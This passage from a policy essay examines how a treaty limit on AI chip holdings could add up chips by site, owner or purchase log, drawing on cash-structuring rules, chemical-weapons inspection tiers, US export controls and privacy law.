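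Kryś and colleagues are less confident, mainly because they doubt that providers will start sharing information soon enough. They agree that the volume of data a group of chips exchanges, and the addresses it communicates with, might reveal a divided run, but without shared records each provider would see only its own part. In 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. They also think operators could probably disguise their communication patterns, which would weaken the argument that regular traffic can reveal a run. In the INTELLECT-1 run, sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

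The two papers are closer than this suggests, since Kryś and colleagues refer readers to Seferis and Fist for concrete proposals. Seferis and Fist ask whether detection would work if providers cooperated, and accept that the main obstacle is getting governments to agree on a common system. Kryś and colleagues put more weight on the fact that no such system exists.

American policy gives some support to both views. A 2023 executive order required cloud providers to verify foreign customers and report very large clusters. Ansari takes this as evidence that such reporting is practical, though nobody had tested its accuracy against customers trying to deceive. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 again requires suppliers to look into who is renting chips, but its threshold is too high to reveal a run divided into small parts.

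## What could a chip limit borrow from the older rules?

Under the draft agreement, inspectors may never find a network link between chips in two cities. The cash rules add up cash amounts by person instead of by place, and a chip limit could do the same.

### Six companies with 12 chips each

Suppose one investor controls six companies. Each has an office in a different city and buys 12 H100s, which makes 72 in all. Whether the investor has exceeded the limit of 16 depends on the aggregation rule:

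| What the law adds together | Largest total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at one site | 12 | Nobody is over the limit |
| Chips bought by one company | 12 | Nobody is over the limit |
| Chips under common control | 72 | The investor is 56 chips over |
| Chips at one site or on one network (the draft's rule) | 12, or 72 if the sites are linked | Over the limit only if inspectors can show the link |

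On the draft's assumptions, 12 chips would take about 2.6 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which its ban begins. All 72 chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would take about 161 days.

The law would have to count chips both by site and by common control. If three unrelated firms with 12 chips each shared a server room, the room would hold 36 chips, but a count by common control would give only 12 for each firm.

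The cash rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" one person, so a chip rule with the same wording would also cover chips that an employee or a friend bought for the investor. But a bank adds up only one business day's cash, and chips last for years, so a chip rule would have to count everything the investor still held, no matter when they bought it. The cash rule also combines transactions only if the bank knows they belong together. A dealer who sold to one of the six companies would have no reason to connect it to the other five unless the law made dealers ask who owned their customers.

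American export controls show how companies can get around a restriction when regulators don't check who owns the buyer. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but after the Commerce Department changed its enforcement in May 2025, those companies could buy through subsidiaries in most other countries, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance saying that such sales need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese firms this way. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says the number is unclear.

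### Punishing a deliberate split

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, bars governments from breaking up clusters to escape the limit. That ban would not cover the investor, whose 72 chips were never together. It also binds only governments, so each would need its own law for private owners.

An offence modelled on the cash law would forbid dividing chips among buyers or sites to stay below the limit. The investor would then commit a crime even if nobody connected the six offices, but a company that put 12 chips in each of six branches because staff there needed them would not. Prosecutors would have to tell the two apart, mostly from messages, payments and what the owners did with the chips. They have found purpose hard to prove in cash cases, though a purchase of 12 H100s costs roughly $375,000 and should leave more records than a bank deposit.

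### A log that can refuse a sale

A chip limit could add up one buyer's purchases across sellers, as the rules on cold medicine do. Dealers could report each chip sale to a shared database, which would block any sale that took a buyer above 16 H100-equivalents unless the chips were going to a declared facility. The database would also have to record resales and scrapped chips, or a buyer could reach the limit while owning few chips. The allowance could not renew each month as it does under the medicine rules, because even someone who bought 16 H100s a year would have 64 after four years.

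All six of the investor's purchases would pass a check against this log, because each company has its own name and stays within the limit, just as members of a smurfing ring do. Someone who wanted 1,000 H100s would need 63 buyers.

Recruiting buyers for chips would be harder than recruiting people to buy cold medicine, however. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the organiser would have to give each buyer that much or find people who already had it, and then trust them with the chips. This helps the authorities, but mainly against criminals with limited money. A government that wanted to cheat could easily set up 63 companies.

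Regulators would also have to decide whether the log should block a sale or let it go through and alert an inspector. Blocking cold medicine sales deprived police of evidence they had used to get search warrants. The draft's aim is to find new clusters, which is a reason to record suspicious sales rather than refuse them, at least where inspectors can follow the chips.

### Tiers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the threshold for inspecting a site is usually ten times the threshold for declaring it. If the inspection threshold for chips were 16 H100-equivalents, the same ratio would put the declaration threshold at 1.6, so anyone with two H100s would have to declare them.

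All six companies would then have to file a form naming their owners, and an official could notice the same person on every form. That would reveal the investor's holdings without any search for a network link. The drawback is that many small laboratories and businesses would have to file too. Dishonest owners could fail to file, as the West Fertilizer Company did, but that would itself be an offence, and easier to prove than the owner's purpose.

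The Convention's rule on past activity could also help. A chemical plant stays open to inspection for three years after its output falls below the threshold. If the same rule applied to chips, a cluster cut from 24 chips to 12 would stay open to inspection for three years, whatever the reason for the cut.

If Anyone Builds It discusses a different kind of tier, which would phase in the rule. Governments might declare every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and so on down. That would let inspectors start with what they can find, but the same source notes that it would also give states more time to hide chips.

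### Accounting from the factory

Nuclear inspectors compare what should be in a plant with what they find there. For chips in one country, the equivalent would be:

chips outside declared facilities = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips in declared facilities

Most of these figures come from the treaty text. An international agency would track new chips from the factory, and production would stop at any plant the agency could not monitor. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, so a government could not explain a missing server just by saying its chips had broken.

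Suppose a country has received a million H100s, exported 20,000, destroyed 30,000 and placed 930,000 in declared facilities. The other 20,000 could be spread across 1,250 lawful clusters of 16 or held in one hidden data centre that could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Inspectors could tell the difference only if they knew where the lawful small clusters were.

### Why the draft has no full register

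The treaty text asks governments to make "reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips" to detect new clusters. The accompanying notes apply this to sales above one H100-equivalent. If that threshold applied to each sale separately, a buyer could avoid it by ordering single H100s from different dealers, so governments would need to add up each buyer's orders here too.

The authors considered requiring people to register every such chip and sale but stopped short for two reasons. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters. They also expect other measures to reveal new clusters, especially protection for whistleblowers, who could report secretly and receive asylum.

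Neither reason is very strong. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling suggests that a lot of chips could start out unaccounted for, even if China joined and declared many of them. Tip-offs would be of limited use because the treaty allows the agency only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless its council raises the number. Inspecting a run spread over 63 sites would use up more than three years' allowance if the host government refused to help.

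The treaty may already come closer to a register than its notes imply. Another article forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips that the international agency does not authorise and track. If governments applied this literally, the agency would have a record of every new chip and every later resale, missing only the loose chips that people already owned. A register would therefore add less burden than it first seems, but the draft already entails the loss of privacy that a register would bring.

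### Quantity limits in export rules

The United States has used several quantity limits for chips since 2025. They measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Rule | Limit | What it adds together | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s | Deliveries to one final recipient | Abandoned May 2025, formally removed November 2026 |
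| Country quota, January 2025 | 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s | Exports to one country, except low-volume ones | Abandoned and removed with the exception |
| H200 cap, January 2026 | Half of US sales of the same chip | All exports of that chip to China and Macau | In force |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | Computing that one data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies from listed countries | In force |

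The first two limits belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days to control chip exports worldwide. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the low-volume limit as 26.9 million TPP per final recipient per calendar year. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says deliveries within this limit did not count towards the country quota. Thirty recipients just under the limit could therefore have received more in one year than the entire quota described in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. One owner could have arranged this through linked companies if regulators had treated them as separate recipients.

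Nobody found out whether buyers would have done this. Most of the rule's provisions required compliance from 15 May 2025 (BIS, 2025), but the Trump administration decided that month not to enforce it. It was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The cap on the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, is instead a percentage of domestic shipments. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters may apply to sell H200s and similar chips to China if the total computing capacity sent there stays within 50 percent of what American customers have received of the same product. Independent American laboratories test samples before each shipment, and BIS checks the exporters' figures.

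Chinese buyers can't get around this cap by splitting orders, because it covers the country's total, but it has other weaknesses. It applies to each product separately, so every additional model that qualifies brings its own allowance. The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment, so it can include chips that data centres have since retired. The exporter's figures also leave out smuggled chips.

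Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. They report that Beijing has approved imports selectively, sometimes requiring firms to buy Chinese chips too. Chinese policy could therefore keep sales under the cap whether or not American officials could enforce it. Tang and Tran also expect the conditions on the chips' use to be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

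The November 2026 rule comes closest to counting by common control, because it takes into account a customer's ultimate parent company. Katten adds that it treats a later change of customers as a new transfer of the chips, so a data centre can't start with ordinary clients and later switch to restricted ones. But the rule adds up computing only across linked data centres. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unlinked data centres, 2,100 in total, without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to customers from the listed countries. Such planning is lawful, and it shows how quickly an aggregation rule affects the way companies arrange their sites. It is too early for evidence of evasion.

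### What cloud providers would have to check

Counting by person requires someone to establish who each person is, and for rented chips that would be the cloud provider. Under the November rule, suppliers must collect the results of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies from the listed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by early 2026, would extend export controls to cloud computing.

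Customers can also split up rented computing, a practice called compute structuring. Participants in Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a customer could spread a job over about ten clusters, providers would have to start monitoring at a tenth of the size that regulators cared about. Providers would also have to compare accounts for signs of coordination, such as the timing of jobs or a shared means of payment.

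Most of the accounts compared would belong to researchers and businesses with nothing to hide. Some participants replied that a threshold meant for the most advanced models would still be far above ordinary use. That is a fair answer for thresholds of hundreds of chips but not for a limit of 16, because monitoring from a tenth of the limit would begin with customers who rent two.

### Innocent owners

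Making it an offence to split transactions to avoid a threshold can hurt people who meant no harm, as the IRS seizures from shopkeepers did. A start-up might appear to be evading a chip limit if it bought 12 chips now and 12 next year in another office, even if it was only waiting until it had the money. Counting all chips under common control would also catch harmless owners, because their purpose would not matter. A university whose ten departments each kept 12 unconnected chips would be treated as the owner of 120.

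Regulators could reduce the harm by asking owners to declare their chips first and prosecuting only those who refused or lied. This suits chips better than cash, because the owner can still move split chips to a declared facility, whereas a split deposit has already been made by the time an official discovers it. It would also make splitting less risky, since owners who were caught would at first only have to file a declaration. Governments could keep criminal charges for owners who had linked their sites, because an innocent explanation is less likely in those cases.

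Owners also need to know the rule in advance. BIS now maintains that renting computing to Chinese companies from data centres abroad has broken its rules since 2023, although many in the industry had understood that it was allowed. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. A chip limit that depended on control or purpose would be more open to disputes like this than one that only counted the chips in a room.

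### Privacy and property in American courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but courts give people less protection for records they hand to a business than for their private papers. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government may generally require cloud providers to report objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. But Lu contends that customers who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in its contents, so forcing a provider to decrypt the data could be an unconstitutional search. She also argues that ordering providers to build decryption tools would violate the First Amendment, because it would compel them to write code, which is a form of expression.

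Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services designed to prevent their own staff from reading customers' data, so the question would arise in practice. A rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs, along with names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. But it would have applied only to models that might help with malicious hacking, and BIS did not explain in the proposal how a provider would identify such a model without examining it.

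Lu's argument comes from a law student's article and binds no court. If it is right, a limit on quantity would be easier to defend than a rule about dangerous capabilities, because enforcing it requires chip counts, hours, traffic volumes and customers' identities, information that her argument would mostly allow inspectors to collect. Checking what the chips were doing would be harder to defend. The treaty suggests, for example, rerunning a customer's declared work at an international facility, which inspectors could not do without the code and data.

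The ruling against California's one-gun-a-month law in *Nguyen v. Bonta* would probably not apply to a chip limit, because it was based on the Second Amendment and the Constitution contains no similar right to own computer chips. American courts usually uphold limits on ordinary goods if the legislature had a rational reason for them, and the federal limits on cold medicine have been in force since 2006.

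Owners would have to find other grounds. They might claim that the government took their property by making them move their chips, but the draft weakens that claim by leaving the chips in private ownership and allowing remote use. A developer might instead argue that a ban on training above a certain size restricts speech. That argument could start from Lu's view of code as expression, but her article concerns what the government may force providers to write, and a court could accept her view without recognizing a right to train a model of any size.
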